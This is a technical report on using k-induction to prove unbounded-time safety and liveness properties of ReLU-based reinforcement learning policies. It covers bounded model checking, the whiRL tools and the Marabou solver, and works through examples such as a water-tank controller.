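# k-Induction for Proving Unbounded-Time Properties of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies

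## Neural policies in a loop and the limit of bounded checks

k-induction is a method for proving that a system never misbehaves, however long it runs. It comes from the verification of hardware and software. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to neural networks that make one decision after another, such as how fast a computer should send data over the internet. In its basic form, the argument shows that k good steps in a row always lead to another good one. An older method, bounded model checking, examines only a fixed number of steps and leaves everything after them open.

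### Policies and ReLU networks

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step, the controller receives a description of the current state of its surroundings, outputs an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the controller to increase the expected total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy. Verification usually starts after training, when the network's weights are fixed. The network is then an ordinary mathematical function, though often one that people cannot interpret.

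Most of the networks in this field are ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy network with two inputs. On the input (1, 1), its first two neurons compute ReLU(1 + 2 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5 + 1 + 2) = 0. The next layer turns these into 0 and 9, and the output is 0 − 2·9 = −18. Every hidden neuron is either on and passes its sum along, or off and outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network computes a single linear formula. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, which makes exact reasoning about it possible.

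A real example is Aurora, a policy for internet congestion control, which decides how quickly a computer sends data. In the version that Eliyahu and colleagues studied, the input consists of 30 numbers: three statistics about delay and packet loss for each of the last ten changes of the sending rate. The single output raises the rate if positive, lowers it if negative and leaves it unchanged if zero. The network has only 48 hidden neurons. Small networks are common in this area because engineers choose the inputs by hand, so the network does not have to extract them from raw data.

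### The policy and its environment as one system

Each action a policy takes affects the situation it must act in next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy can be robust at every single step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors add up over a long run. Verification must therefore cover the policy together with its environment.

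The standard model for this is a transition system, which consists of a set S of possible states, a set I of initial states, and a relation T, where T(x, x′) holds if state x′ can directly follow state x. In work on learned policies, a state is usually an input to the neural network, so T(x, x′) holds if the environment could produce x′ after the action the network chooses for x. The neural network is deterministic, but the environment may not be, so one state can have many successors. Aurora's input is a sliding window, so the next input contains the same history shifted by one place, plus a new entry for how the network traffic responds. Eliyahu and colleagues let I contain every state because a congestion controller should cope with any situation.

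When the environment is too complicated to describe exactly, the usual remedy is to let T include every transition that can happen and perhaps some that cannot. If this permissive model has no violations, neither does the real system. A violation in the model may depend on an impossible transition, so someone has to check it.

A small invented system will be useful below. A pump fills a tank whose level x must stay at or below 20 litres. The tank starts empty. In each step the policy N adds N(x) litres and a household draws off some amount w between 0 and ½ litre, so T(x, x′) holds if x′ = x + N(x) − w for some such w. Suppose that training has produced two candidate policies, each made of two ReLU neurons:

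- the early-stopping policy, N(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − 19)), which adds one litre per step up to a level of 19, then less, and nothing from 20 on;
- the late-stopping policy, N(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − 24)), which does the same with 24 and 25 in place of 19 and 20.

### Safety and liveness

Requirements on such systems come in two kinds, safety and liveness. A safety property requires that the system never reaches a bad state, such as the tank's level exceeding 20 litres. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening. For Aurora, a natural liveness property is that the sending rate eventually rises if network conditions stay excellent.

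A finite run that ends in a bad state refutes a safety property, but refuting a liveness property takes an infinite run, because a good state may still follow any finite one. The simplest such counterexample is a loop, in which the run returns to a state it has already visited without passing through a good state and can therefore repeat forever. As Eliyahu and colleagues note, a system with infinitely many states can also violate liveness without ever repeating a state, and a search for loops misses such runs.

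### What a solver can answer

A verification query for a neural network consists of the network N, a precondition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output. Q is normally the negation of the property we want to prove. The solver searches for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If it returns SAT, such an input exists, and the solver supplies it as a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. If it returns UNSAT, no such input exists, so the property holds for every input that satisfies P, even if there are infinitely many. Often the solver runs out of time before it returns either answer. For the toy network above, suppose we want to prove that the output is always positive. P allows every input, Q requires the output to be at most zero, and the solver returns SAT with a counterexample such as (1, 1), where the output is −18.

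Most studies of k-induction on learned policies use the Marabou solver. It began as a new implementation of the procedure introduced in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which extended a linear arithmetic solver to handle ReLU constraints. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current design. Marabou first computes bounds on each neuron's value, which often settle whether the neuron is on or off. For the undecided neurons, it splits the problem into cases and searches each one for a solution. For some UNSAT answers, it can also output a certificate that a separate program checks.

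The problem is hard because n undecided neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. It is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Marabou is also no longer an obvious choice for speed. It came second in the field's annual competition in 2023, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT in the first three places and does not include Marabou among the seven ranked tools. Marabou is convenient for policies because a user can add constraints between the inputs and outputs of several networks, which a run of several steps requires.

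### Bounded model checking

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced bounded model checking in 1999 for systems with finitely many states, such as digital circuits. The idea is to give up on runs of arbitrary length and search for a violation among the first k states. For a safety property with bad states B, the query is

$$\exists x_1,\dots,x_k.\;\; I(x_1)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i,x_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i).$$

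The bounded check searches for a sequence of k states that starts in an initial state, follows the transition relation throughout, and contains at least one bad state. For a liveness property, the last condition becomes that none of the k states is good and the final state equals an earlier one.

One can put this question to a network solver by placing k copies of the policy side by side and treating them as a single larger network. The first copy receives $x_1$, the second $x_2$, and so on. The precondition P requires that $x_1$ is an initial state and that T links each input to the next. Since T depends on the action, P must also include the outputs of the copies, which Marabou allows. Q is the condition that one of the states is bad. Wu and colleagues describe researchers applying the same construction to a robot's navigation policy, with the extra constraint that the last state equals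 the first. The solver found infinite loops, some of which also occurred on the physical robot.

A SAT result is definite if T is accurate. An UNSAT result is definite only for the k states in the query, so the system may be safe forever or fail at the next step. In the tank example, k = 21 covers the initial state and 20 steps. The level can rise by at most one litre per step, so it cannot exceed 20 within this horizon, and the solver returns UNSAT for both policies. The two policies behave identically up to this point because their outputs differ only at levels above 19. With k = 22, the solver returns SAT for the late-stopping policy, because if the household draws no water, the policy adds another litre at level 20 and the level reaches 21 at step 21. Under the early-stopping policy, the level never exceeds 20.

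For a finite system, k can be chosen large enough that nothing new can happen after k steps. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, call this number the completeness threshold. For a simple safety property, it is the number of steps within which the system can reach every reachable state. The threshold can be enormous. A 32-bit counter that starts at zero, for example, needs more than four billion steps to reach its last value. Policies like Aurora take real numbers as inputs and so have infinitely many states, and for them a threshold may not exist.

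Large values of k also require more computation. A query over k copies of a network with n neurons has up to $2^{kn}$ on/off patterns. Aurora's 48 hidden neurons give up to $2^{48}$ patterns for one copy and $2^{432}$ for nine. Solvers rule out most of these without checking them individually, but queries still take longer in practice as k grows.

### whiRL 1.0

Eliyahu and colleagues combined these pieces in a tool called whiRL, which they presented at the networking conference SIGCOMM in August 2021. It is now called whiRL 1.0 to distinguish it from its successor, which added k-induction. The user supplies the neural network, the ranges of its inputs, the sets of initial and bad (or good) states, the transition relation and k. whiRL 1.0 then builds the query and passes it to Marabou.

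The team tested it on Aurora and two other published policies. Pensieve picks the resolution for the next few seconds of a streamed video, and DeepRM assigns computing jobs to a cluster. All three had to be changed first, so the results concern close variants of the published systems. Aurora's original network used a smooth activation function that Marabou could not handle at the time, so the team substituted ReLUs and retrained the network, which earned similar rewards. Pensieve and DeepRM originally output probabilities over actions, and the team trained versions that always choose a single action.

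| Policy | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | If conditions stay excellent, the rate eventually changes | No violation up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | If conditions stay excellent, the rate eventually rises | Violation at k = 2 |
| Aurora | Under high packet loss with low delay, the rate falls at once | Violation at k = 1 |
| Aurora | Under persistent high packet loss with low delay, the rate eventually falls | No violation up to k = 8, time-out at 9 and 10 |
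| Pensieve | If downloads are fast, the video does not stay at the lowest resolution | Violation at every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | If downloads are slow, the video does not stay above the lowest resolution | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |

In the counterexample to the second Aurora requirement, the policy keeps lowering its rate under excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum, and then stays there. Amir and colleagues later wrote that whiRL 1.0 had been unable to verify this property, although the earlier paper reports a counterexample to it. For Pensieve, the counterexamples are short videos that play almost entirely at the lowest resolution although the connection could support a higher one.

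The clean results are much weaker. For the last Aurora requirement, queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes from 4 to 6 and hours at 7 and 8. At k = 9 the solver failed to finish within 24 hours. The team ran it on a single processor thread, so better hardware would have allowed more steps, but probably not many at this rate of growth. For comparison, Biere and colleagues wrote in 2003 that bounded checks of circuits worked well up to roughly 60 to 80 cycles. Eight states are a very short part of a congestion controller's working life, and the result does not rule out that it can get stuck in a longer loop.

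Pensieve is a milder case because videos end. Its input includes the number of segments still to play, so no state can recur and searching for loops is useless. whiRL 1.0 instead looked for k successive states, none of them good. Finding no violation at k = 8 gives some information about videos of about half a minute, but not about films.

DeepRM's four requirements each concern a single decision, for instance that the policy should not schedule a job when no resources are free. Checking such a requirement takes only one copy of the network, and if the query allows every relevant state as a starting point, an UNSAT result proves the requirement for every step of every run. whiRL 1.0 proved one of the four requirements and found violations of the other three, in seconds. A bounded tool can therefore fully prove requirements about single decisions. For requirements that span several steps,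 Amir and colleagues concluded that whiRL 1.0 could prove properties of practical interest only under very strong assumptions, such as that every run ends after a handful of steps.

Solvers have improved considerably since 2021, but most of the effort has gone into verifying single decisions. In a July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues still class most verification tools, including Marabou, as methods that check one step at a time. They name scalability as the main obstacle to checking longer runs and found no standard benchmarks for comparing methods that attempt this. A faster solver would push the time-out for Aurora beyond k = 9, but an UNSAT answer to a bounded query would still cover only the states in that query.

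## The k-induction argument and its two queries

k-induction adds a second query to the bounded check of the first k states. The second query ignores the initial states and asks whether k good states in a row, starting anywhere, can lead to a bad one. If the solver returns UNSAT to both, no run of any length contains a bad state.

Ordinary induction proves a claim about whole numbers by proving it for 0 and then showing that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1. For Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, assuming the claim for one number is often not enough to prove it for the next. The proof then checks the first two numbers and shows that if the claim holds for two consecutive numbers, it holds for the one after them. k-induction does the same with k consecutive states of a transition system.

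### Base case and inductive step

Let I, T and B stand for the initial states, the transition relation and the bad states, as before, and call a state good if it is not bad. The base case is the bounded model checking query, with the states now numbered from 0:

$$\exists s_0,\dots,s_{k-1}.\;\; I(s_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-2} T(s_i,s_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=0}^{k-1} B(s_i).$$

The inductive step is the query

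$$\exists s_0,\dots,s_k.\;\; \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}\bigl(\neg B(s_i)\wedge T(s_i,s_{i+1})\bigr)\;\wedge\; B(s_k).$$

The inductive step does not require $s_0$ to be in I, so $s_0$ can be any good state, including one the system never reaches. A property is k-inductive if both queries are UNSAT for that k. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction, which requires every initial state to be good and every successor of a good state to be good.

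For a neural policy, the inductive step contains k transitions and therefore k copies of the network. It needs one more copy if the action taken in $s_k$ determines whether that state is bad.

### Why two UNSAT answers are enough

Suppose both queries are UNSAT and some run $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ nevertheless contains a bad state. Let $s_n$ be the first one.

- If n < k, the first k states of the run satisfy the base query, which contradicts its UNSAT answer.
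- If n ≥ k, the k states just before $s_n$ are all good, because $s_n$ is the first bad state. Those k states followed by $s_n$ satisfy the inductive step, which contradicts its UNSAT answer.

So no run contains a bad state. The proof does not depend on the length of the run, the number of possible states or the network's internal structure, so it carries over from circuits to policies with real-valued inputs.

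The case n < k has a small gap. The base query covers only sequences of exactly k states, so it misses a run that ends in a bad state sooner. This cannot happen if every state has a successor. The gap is also harmless if the user starts at k = 1 and works upwards, because the earlier checks have already covered the shorter runs.

Induction with k = 1 proves that the early-stopping policy never lets the level of the water tank from the previous section exceed 20 litres. The base case holds because the tank starts empty. For the inductive step, take any level x ≤ 20. If x is at most 19, the policy adds one litre, and if x is between 19 and 20, it adds exactly 20 − x. The new level is at most 20 in both cases, so the query for the inductive step is UNSAT. This query contains a single copy of the network. For the late-stopping policy, the same query is SAT, because a level of 20 is good and can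 lead to 21.

Lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) end with a reminder that k-induction needs both formulas. The tank shows what goes wrong without the base case. Under the early-stopping policy, if the level is at least 5 litres, the next level is too, because the policy adds more than the household can draw until the tank is nearly full. The inductive step for the property "the level is at least 5 litres" is therefore UNSAT, but the property is false from the start because the tank begins empty.

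As in bounded model checking, a SAT answer to the base case refutes the property. If the base case is UNSAT and the inductive step is SAT, the property may be true or false, and the usual response is to increase k by one and repeat.

If a property is k-inductive, it is also (k + 1)-inductive. The inductive step stays UNSAT because any sequence of k + 1 good states followed by a bad one contains a sequence of k good states followed by a bad one. The longer base case stays UNSAT because the proof for k already shows that no run contains a bad state. A larger k may therefore prove properties that a smaller k cannot, and it never invalidates an existing proof, but its queries take more computation.

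### Origin in circuit verification

The k-induction method comes from *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000). According to Sheeran's lecture slides, *SAT-based verification*, Stålmarck thought of it during someone else's talk on inductive proofs of circuits.

Sheeran and colleagues arrive at induction by looking for a rule for when to stop a bounded search. The search checks states at distance 0, 1, 2 and so on from the initial states, and on a safe circuit it would otherwise never end. They first propose stopping when no path of the current length, without repeated states, starts from an initial state, or when none ends in a bad state. They then change the second condition to consider only paths whose earlier states are all good, since if an earlier state were bad, a shorter path would do. The second condition is then the inductive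 step.

Their version also requires the states in the inductive step to differ from one another. In a finite system, this guarantees that the method can prove or refute each property at some k, because a path without repeated states cannot be longer than the number of states. Without the requirement, the method can fail to prove a true property at every k. In systems with infinitely many states, it can fail even with the requirement.

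The researchers tested the method on circuit designs from the chip maker Xilinx, checking whether each optimised circuit always gives the same output as a reference version. Ordinary induction took about one second on a 64-bit counter. An 11-bit counter whose output passed through one, two or three extra storage stages needed k = 3, 7 and 11 consecutive good states, and took 46, 283 and 526 seconds. The researchers attributed this steep rise to how they had phrased the property. They also observed that the longest chain of storage elements in a circuit usually sets a lower limit on k, so it makes sense to start there. Starting at zero wastes time, because the queries that fail at a small k often take much longer than the final, successful one.

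In 2003, de Moura, Rueß and Sorea extended k-induction to systems with infinitely many states, which include any policy that takes real numbers as input. In their work on learned policies, Amir and colleagues cite Wahl's two-page note *The k-Induction Principle* (2013) and a 2002 paper by Biere, Artho and Schuppan on reducing liveness checks to safety checks.

### An example that needs k = 2

A simple example is a system whose state is a pair of numbers (x, y) and whose network is a single ReLU neuron. At each step, y becomes the new x and the network computes the new y from the old x, so (x, y) moves to (y, ReLU(0.5x)). The state is thus a sliding window of length two. Initially, x and y both lie between 0 and 1. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.

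The property is true, since every new value is half of an earlier one. With k = 1, the base case is UNSAT because y starts at 1 or below, but the inductive step is SAT. The solver may return the state (10, 0.5), which is good because 0.5 ≤ 1, and its successor (0.5, 5), which is bad.

This is a spurious counterexample, a sequence that makes the inductive step fail but cannot occur in a real run. In a real run, x is at most 1 at the start and afterwards equals the previous y, so x can be 10 only if y was 10 one step earlier. But the query with k = 1 begins at (10, 0.5), with no earlier step, so nothing in it rules out x = 10.

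With k = 2, the inductive step contains three states:

$$s_0=(x_0,\,y_0),\qquad s_1=(y_0,\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_0)),\qquad s_2=(\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_0),\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5y_0)).$$

The state $s_2$ is bad only if ReLU(0.5y₀) > 1, which requires the neuron to be on and y₀ > 2. But $s_0$ is good, so y₀ ≤ 1 and the y-value of $s_2$ is at most 0.5. This query is therefore UNSAT. The base case now covers two states. The first has y₀ ≤ 1, and the second has a y-value of at most 0.5 because x₀ ≤ 1, so the base-case query is also UNSAT. Therefore y ≤ 1 holds forever.

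The troublesome state (10, 0.5) cannot appear in a solution to this longer query. If it were $s_0$, then $s_1$ would be (0.5, 5), which is bad. If it were $s_1$, then $s_0$ would have y = 10, which is also bad.

*Property-Directed k-Induction* (Jovanović and Dutertre, 2016) gives an example with an unpredictable environment. The next x is (3x + 2y)/5, the next y can be any number strictly between −1 and 1, and both start at 0. The property is |x| < 1. With k = 1, the solver can pick x = 0 and y = 3, which makes the next x equal to 1.2. With k = 2, the y used in the last transition was produced by an earlier transition, so it lies between −1 and 1. The last x is a weighted average of two numbers with absolute values below 1, which proves the property. In both examples, one transition is enough to replace an impossible value with a possible one.

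### The ordinary invariant inside every k-inductive property

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains all initial states and that no transition leaves. If all its states are good, the property holds by ordinary induction. In the example, the set y ≤ 1 is not an inductive invariant, because a transition from (10, 0.5) leaves it. But every k-inductive property contains an inductive invariant that we can describe directly.

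Let W be the set of good states from which every path of at most k − 1 further steps also stays among the good states. If the property is k-inductive, W is an inductive invariant:

- W contains every initial state, because the base case excludes bad states from the first k states of every run.
- No transition leaves W. Take a state $s_0$ in W, a successor $s_1$, and any path $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k$ that continues from there. The states $s_0$ to $s_{k-1}$ are good because $s_0$ is in W. By the inductive step, $s_k$ is then good too. Every path of k − 1 steps from $s_1$ therefore stays good, so $s_1$ is in W. (Paths that end sooner are good for the same reason as before: they are part of a path from $s_0$.)

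In the example, k = 2, so W contains the states that are good and whose next state is good. A state is good if y ≤ 1, and its next state is good if ReLU(0.5x) ≤ 1, which means x ≤ 2. The invariant is therefore y ≤ 1 and x ≤ 2. It still holds after a step because the next x equals y, which is at most 1, and the next y is ReLU(0.5x), which is also at most 1. Adding x ≤ 2 to the property is an example of strengthening, which means adding facts to a property until the result is inductive.

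W is also the largest such invariant. Every run that starts in W stays there and so remains good forever, while from any state outside W, some choice by the environment leads to a bad state within k − 1 steps, unless the state is already bad. The limit x ≤ 2 is exact in this sense. For example, from (2.1, 0.5), the next y is 1.05.

Two more examples show how different these hidden invariants can look. Govind V K, Vizel and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolating Strong Induction*, use a counter c that starts at 0, counts up to 64 and then returns to 0, with the property c < 66. The value 65 is good and leads to 66, but no value leads to 65, since 64 goes to 0. A short program in UCLID5's *Inductive Proofs*, a manual page for a verification language, alternately adds 3 to a number x and subtracts 2 from it, starting with an addition at x = 0. It must keep x ≥ 0. (The program also tracks a second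 number, which causes no difficulty.)

| System | Property | A state that defeats k = 1 | Invariant W at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) moves to (y, ReLU(0.5x)) | y ≤ 1 | (10, 0.5) | y ≤ 1 and x ≤ 2 |
| Weighted average with unpredictable y | \|x\| < 1 | x = 0, y = 3 | \|x\| < 1 and \|3x + 2y\| < 5 |
| Counter from 0 to 64 | c < 66 | c = 65 | c < 66 and c ≠ 65 |
| Add 3, then subtract 2 | x ≥ 0 | x = 0, about to subtract | x ≥ 0, and x ≥ 2 before a subtraction |

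With k = 2, the user only has to state the original property, because the extra state in the query makes the facts in the last column unnecessary. The query then needs a second copy of the network. A user who already knows that x ≤ 2 can prove the first example with one copy.

How much work this saves depends on how hard the invariant is to write down. Govind and colleagues note that for systems with finitely many Boolean variables, an ordinary invariant always exists but may be exponentially larger than the k-inductive one, and that the two tend to be of similar size in practice. For systems with numeric variables, the set W still exists, but its definition refers to every possible continuation of a run, so the solver's language may have no formula for it. Some properties are then k-inductive for some k > 1 even though no formula in that language would prove them with k = 1.

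This matters for neural policies in unpredictable environments because a solver such as Marabou cannot simply take "every continuation stays good" as part of a precondition. The two k-induction queries avoid this problem because each is only a check for whether some sequence of states exists.

For finite systems, a program can also extract the invariant while checking only one transition at a time. Gurfinkel and Ivrii, in *K-Induction without Unrolling*, describe an algorithm that starts with a state leading to a violation and checks whether any good state leads to it. If none does, the algorithm excludes the state and tries again. If one does, the algorithm steps back to that earlier state, up to a limit set by k. On the counter, the algorithm would find 65, determine that it has no predecessor and return c < 66 and c ≠ 65. On the (x, y) system, excluding (10, 0.5) alone would achieve little,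 because (10, 0.4) and infinitely many similar states remain. An algorithm must exclude whole regions there, which is a large part of the work in finding invariants automatically.

### The liveness form

For a liveness property, let G be the set of good states. Amir and colleagues use a single query:

$$\exists s_1,\dots,s_k.\;\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(s_i,s_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\neg G(s_i).$$

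This query searches for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good. If the result is UNSAT, every window of k consecutive states contains a good one. An infinite run can be divided into infinitely many such windows, so good states recur forever, with at most k − 1 other states between one and the next.

The liveness argument has no base case because its query does not assume that earlier states were good. The query covers windows of k consecutive states starting at any state, including the first k states of a run. The inductive step for safety, by contrast, assumes that k consecutive states are good and concludes that the next one is too, so a base case must establish that the first k states of a run are good.

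Unlike the loop search in whiRL 1.0, the new query does not require the sequence to start in an initial state or its last state to equal an earlier one. More sequences can satisfy the query, so UNSAT is harder to get and proves more. A loop without good states could be repeated to give a sequence without good states for every k, so one UNSAT answer rules out such loops of every length. It also rules out infinite runs that avoid good states without ever repeating a state, which a loop search misses.

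A SAT answer is weaker here than in the loop search, because it refutes the liveness property only if the sequence starts in an initial state and closes into a loop.

The query proves a property stronger than liveness, which has no deadline. It proves that every starting state leads to a good state within k − 1 steps. Any k consecutive states must therefore include a good one, which is a safety property because a finite run can violate it.

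The method cannot prove a true liveness property when the time to reach a good state has no upper limit across runs. For example, let x start at any number x ≥ 0 and move to ReLU(x − 1), and let x = 0 be the only good state. Every run reaches 0 and stays there, so the liveness property holds. But for any k, the run that starts at x = k visits k states that are not good (k, k − 1, …, 1) before it reaches 0. The query is therefore SAT for every k, and each satisfying assignment is a genuine run from an initial state.

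If x can start no higher than 100 and the state set contains nothing above 100, the longest wait passes through 100 states, and the query is UNSAT at k = 101. A common limit also exists whenever the system is finite and every state is initial, because a long enough sequence without good states would have to repeat a state, and the resulting loop would be a real violation. Unreachable states can prevent the proof even in a finite system, for instance when an unreachable state that is not good leads back to itself.

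For requirements of the form "if conditions stay excellent, the rate eventually rises", the user restricts all k states to excellent conditions and counts a state as good if the policy raises the rate there. UNSAT then means that the policy raises the rate at least once in any k consecutive states with excellent conditions.

### What k counts

Authors define k in ways that differ by one, which matters when comparing results. Here k is the number of good states that the inductive step assumes, so ordinary induction has k = 1. UCLID5, Jovanović and Dutertre, and the formal definition of Govind and colleagues use the same convention. The original paper by Sheeran and colleagues counts the transitions between the assumed good states, so ordinary induction has depth 0 and the Xilinx counter that needed 11 good states has depth 10. The TU Graz slides also assume k + 1 good states for a path of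 length k.

| Convention | Good states assumed | Ordinary induction | The (x, y) example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting states (UCLID5, Jovanović and Dutertre, Govind and colleagues) | k | k = 1 | k = 2 |
| Counting steps between them (Sheeran and colleagues, TU Graz) | k + 1 | k = 0 | k = 1 |

The meaning of k can even shift within a paper. Gurfinkel and Ivrii's definition contains k + 1 good states, but in their worked example they call a property 2-inductive when two good states are enough, which would be k = 1 by their formula.

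In the whiRL 2.0 paper, the liveness formula has k states and k − 1 transitions, so a proof with k = 5 means that a good state occurs no later than four steps after any state. Amir and colleagues give no formula for safety and say only that a similar encoding works. They describe searching for sequences of k states that end in a bad state. Read literally, their k includes the bad state, so ordinary induction would have k = 2, and each safety result would assume one fewer good state than the same k does in this report.

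## Why the inductive step fails on true properties

k-induction fails on true properties mainly because the inductive step can start from good states that no run reaches. If one of them leads to a bad state, the solver can return SAT even though no real run violates the property. Learned policies add further reasons for failure, because the model of their environment usually permits more behavior than the real environment does.

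### Unreachable states

Suppose a property is true, but the solver still finds k good states followed by a bad one. No run can reach any state in this counterexample. The bad state is unreachable because the property is true, and a run that reached any of the earlier states could continue from there to the bad one.

*Beyond k-induction* (Gadelha, Monteiro et al., 2019) gives an example from ordinary software. A program reads numbers in an endless loop and keeps a counter s, which starts at 1 and never exceeds 5. An error occurs only if the program reads a 5 while s is above 5, so it never occurs. But the inductive step can start at s = 6, a value the program can't reach. The counter stays there for as many rounds as k requires, and then reading a 5 triggers the error. Plain k-induction finds such a sequence at every k it tries, so it stops at its preset limit and returns "unknown".

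According to *Boosting k‑Induction with Continuously‑Refined Invariants*, k-induction works for software only if additional invariants support it. But when Gadelha and colleagues added automatically computed ranges for the variables in 4,134 safe C programs, the number of correct proofs rose by only about 7%. However, their tool also proves programs safe by unrolling every loop to its end, so it is unclear how many of the proofs needed induction. Unrolling to the end is impossible for a policy that runs indefinitely.

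### When no k is large enough

Raising k works if and only if the sequences of good states that lead to a bad one have a maximum length. The simplest cause of arbitrarily long sequences is a loop among unreachable good states. *Bounded Model Checking and Induction* (de Moura, Rueß and Sorea, 2003) gives the example of a system with four states, q1 to q4, that never leaves q1 and q2. The unreachable state q3 can return to itself or move to the bad state q4. For any k, the inductive step therefore fails on the sequence that repeats q3 k times and then moves to q4.

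A single ReLU neuron can cause the same problem without a loop. Let the state be a number x that starts at 0 and moves to ReLU(2x), and let the property be x ≤ 1. The only run stays at 0 forever, so the property is true. But a small positive number doubles at every step until it exceeds 1, and by starting closer to 0, the solver can make this take as long as it likes:

| k | Sequence that defeats the inductive step | States that stay good for the next k − 1 steps |
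|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | x ≤ 1 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1, 2 | x ≤ 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 | x ≤ 1/4 |
| any k | $2^{-(k-1)}$, …, 1/2, 1, 2 | x ≤ $2^{-(k-1)}$ |

The last column shows the set W from the previous section, which is an inductive invariant whenever the property is k-inductive. In this example, W is never an inductive invariant, because its largest number doubles and leaves the set. As k grows, W shrinks towards the set x ≤ 0 but never equals it.

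The strengthening x ≤ 0 is inductive with k = 1 because the initial state satisfies it and every state with x ≤ 0 moves to ReLU(2x) = 0. It also implies x ≤ 1, so the proof needs only one copy of the network. Without the strengthening, k-induction cannot prove x ≤ 1 even with a thousand copies.

The state 0 is an unstable equilibrium. A run that starts exactly there stays, but one that starts slightly above it drifts away, slowly at first. The failed proof is a useful warning here, because if the environment could add even a tiny amount to x at each step, the run would leave 0 and eventually pass 1, and the property would be false.

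### Requiring all states to differ

The usual remedy for loops is to require that all states in the sequence differ, as Sheeran and colleagues proposed. This does not cause real violations to be missed, because the shortest run to a bad state never repeats a state. If it did, we could cut out everything between the two visits and get a shorter run to the same bad state.

For finite systems, the requirement makes the method complete, meaning it eventually proves or refutes every safety property. With N states, k = N is always enough. In the four-state example, q3 can now appear only once, and no other good state leads to it, so the proof succeeds at k = 2.

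The condition adds work for the solver because each of the k(k + 1)/2 pairs in a sequence of k + 1 states needs its own constraint. Two inputs to Aurora differ if at least one of their 30 numbers is larger or smaller in one than in the other, which gives the solver 60 alternatives per pair.

Requiring the states to differ may also not help when they are real-valued. In the ReLU(2x) example, each state is twice the one before it, so the states already differ and the sequences in the table remain valid. De Moura and colleagues give an integer example in which x starts at 0 and grows by 2 at each step, and the property is x ≠ 3. The sequence …, −3, −1, 1, 3 makes the inductive step fail for every k. This case is easier to repair because longer sequences need lower starting values. If the model allows only x ≥ 0, the proof succeeds at k = 2. In the ReLU(2x) example, sequences of every length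 fit between 0 and 2, so limiting the range of x does not help.

Requiring a minimum difference between states, such as 0.01, can "prove" false properties, although it ensures that only finitely many states fit into a bounded range. For example, suppose x starts at 0 and grows by 0.001 per step, and the property is x ≤ 1. No two consecutive states differ by at least 0.01, so both queries are UNSAT at k = 1, but x exceeds 1 at step 1,001.

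Every policy on a computer has finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 64-bit format, the smallest positive number is $2^{-1074}$, so the ReLU(2x) property would become provable at k = 1,076. Aurora's 30 inputs, stored as 32-bit numbers, can take up to $2^{960}$ combinations of values, so k-induction's completeness for finite systems has no practical use there.

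De Moura and colleagues generalise the condition so that the query may also exclude pairs of different states if one can replace the other on any path to a violation. If sequences without such pairs have a maximum length, k-induction is complete again. This holds for timed automata, which are finite machines with real-valued clocks, because the clock values fall into finitely many groups that behave alike.

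In the ReLU(2x) example, all positive numbers are interchangeable in this sense because none is an initial state and each can be reached only from another positive number. A query that allows at most one of them per sequence is UNSAT at k = 1. But anyone who has noticed this already knows that the run never reaches a positive number, and so already has the strengthening x ≤ 0.

### Models that permit too much

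The counterexamples above follow the rules of the model and are spurious only because no run reaches their first state. With a learned policy, a counterexample may also contain a state or a transition that is impossible in reality. Such a counterexample can start in an initial state, so the base case can fail too. Raising k often does not help, because the solver can put the impossible transition at the end of a sequence of any length.

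An environment model may permit too many successors. Suppose the designer of the water tank model is unsure how much water the household draws and lets this amount, w, range from −½ to ½ litre. Under the early-stopping policy, the modelled level can then rise from 20 to 20.5 litres, and a run from the empty tank can get there, even though the real household never pours water back. Networks and other complex environments are easy to model too permissively because they can respond to an action in many ways. Marzari and colleagues point out that most verification methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, which is often not the case in real deployments.

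The query may treat inputs as independent even though they depend on each other in reality. The video policy Pensieve receives the throughput and download time of each of the last eight video segments. Throughput is the amount of data divided by the download time. If the query omits this relation, the solver can combine a download time of 15 seconds with a throughput at which the segment would have arrived in one second. Amir and colleagues prevent this by computing each throughput input from the resolution and the download time.

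Other combinations are implausible even though no simple formula connects the inputs. For each of the last ten steps, Aurora receives the trend in delay and the ratio of the average delay to the lowest delay so far. On a real connection, delay can hardly rise during all ten steps while the ratio stays at exactly 1, but the ranges that Amir and colleagues set for the two inputs allow this. Their model has no unreachable states because they treat every Aurora state as initial, but it can still contain histories that no network would produce.

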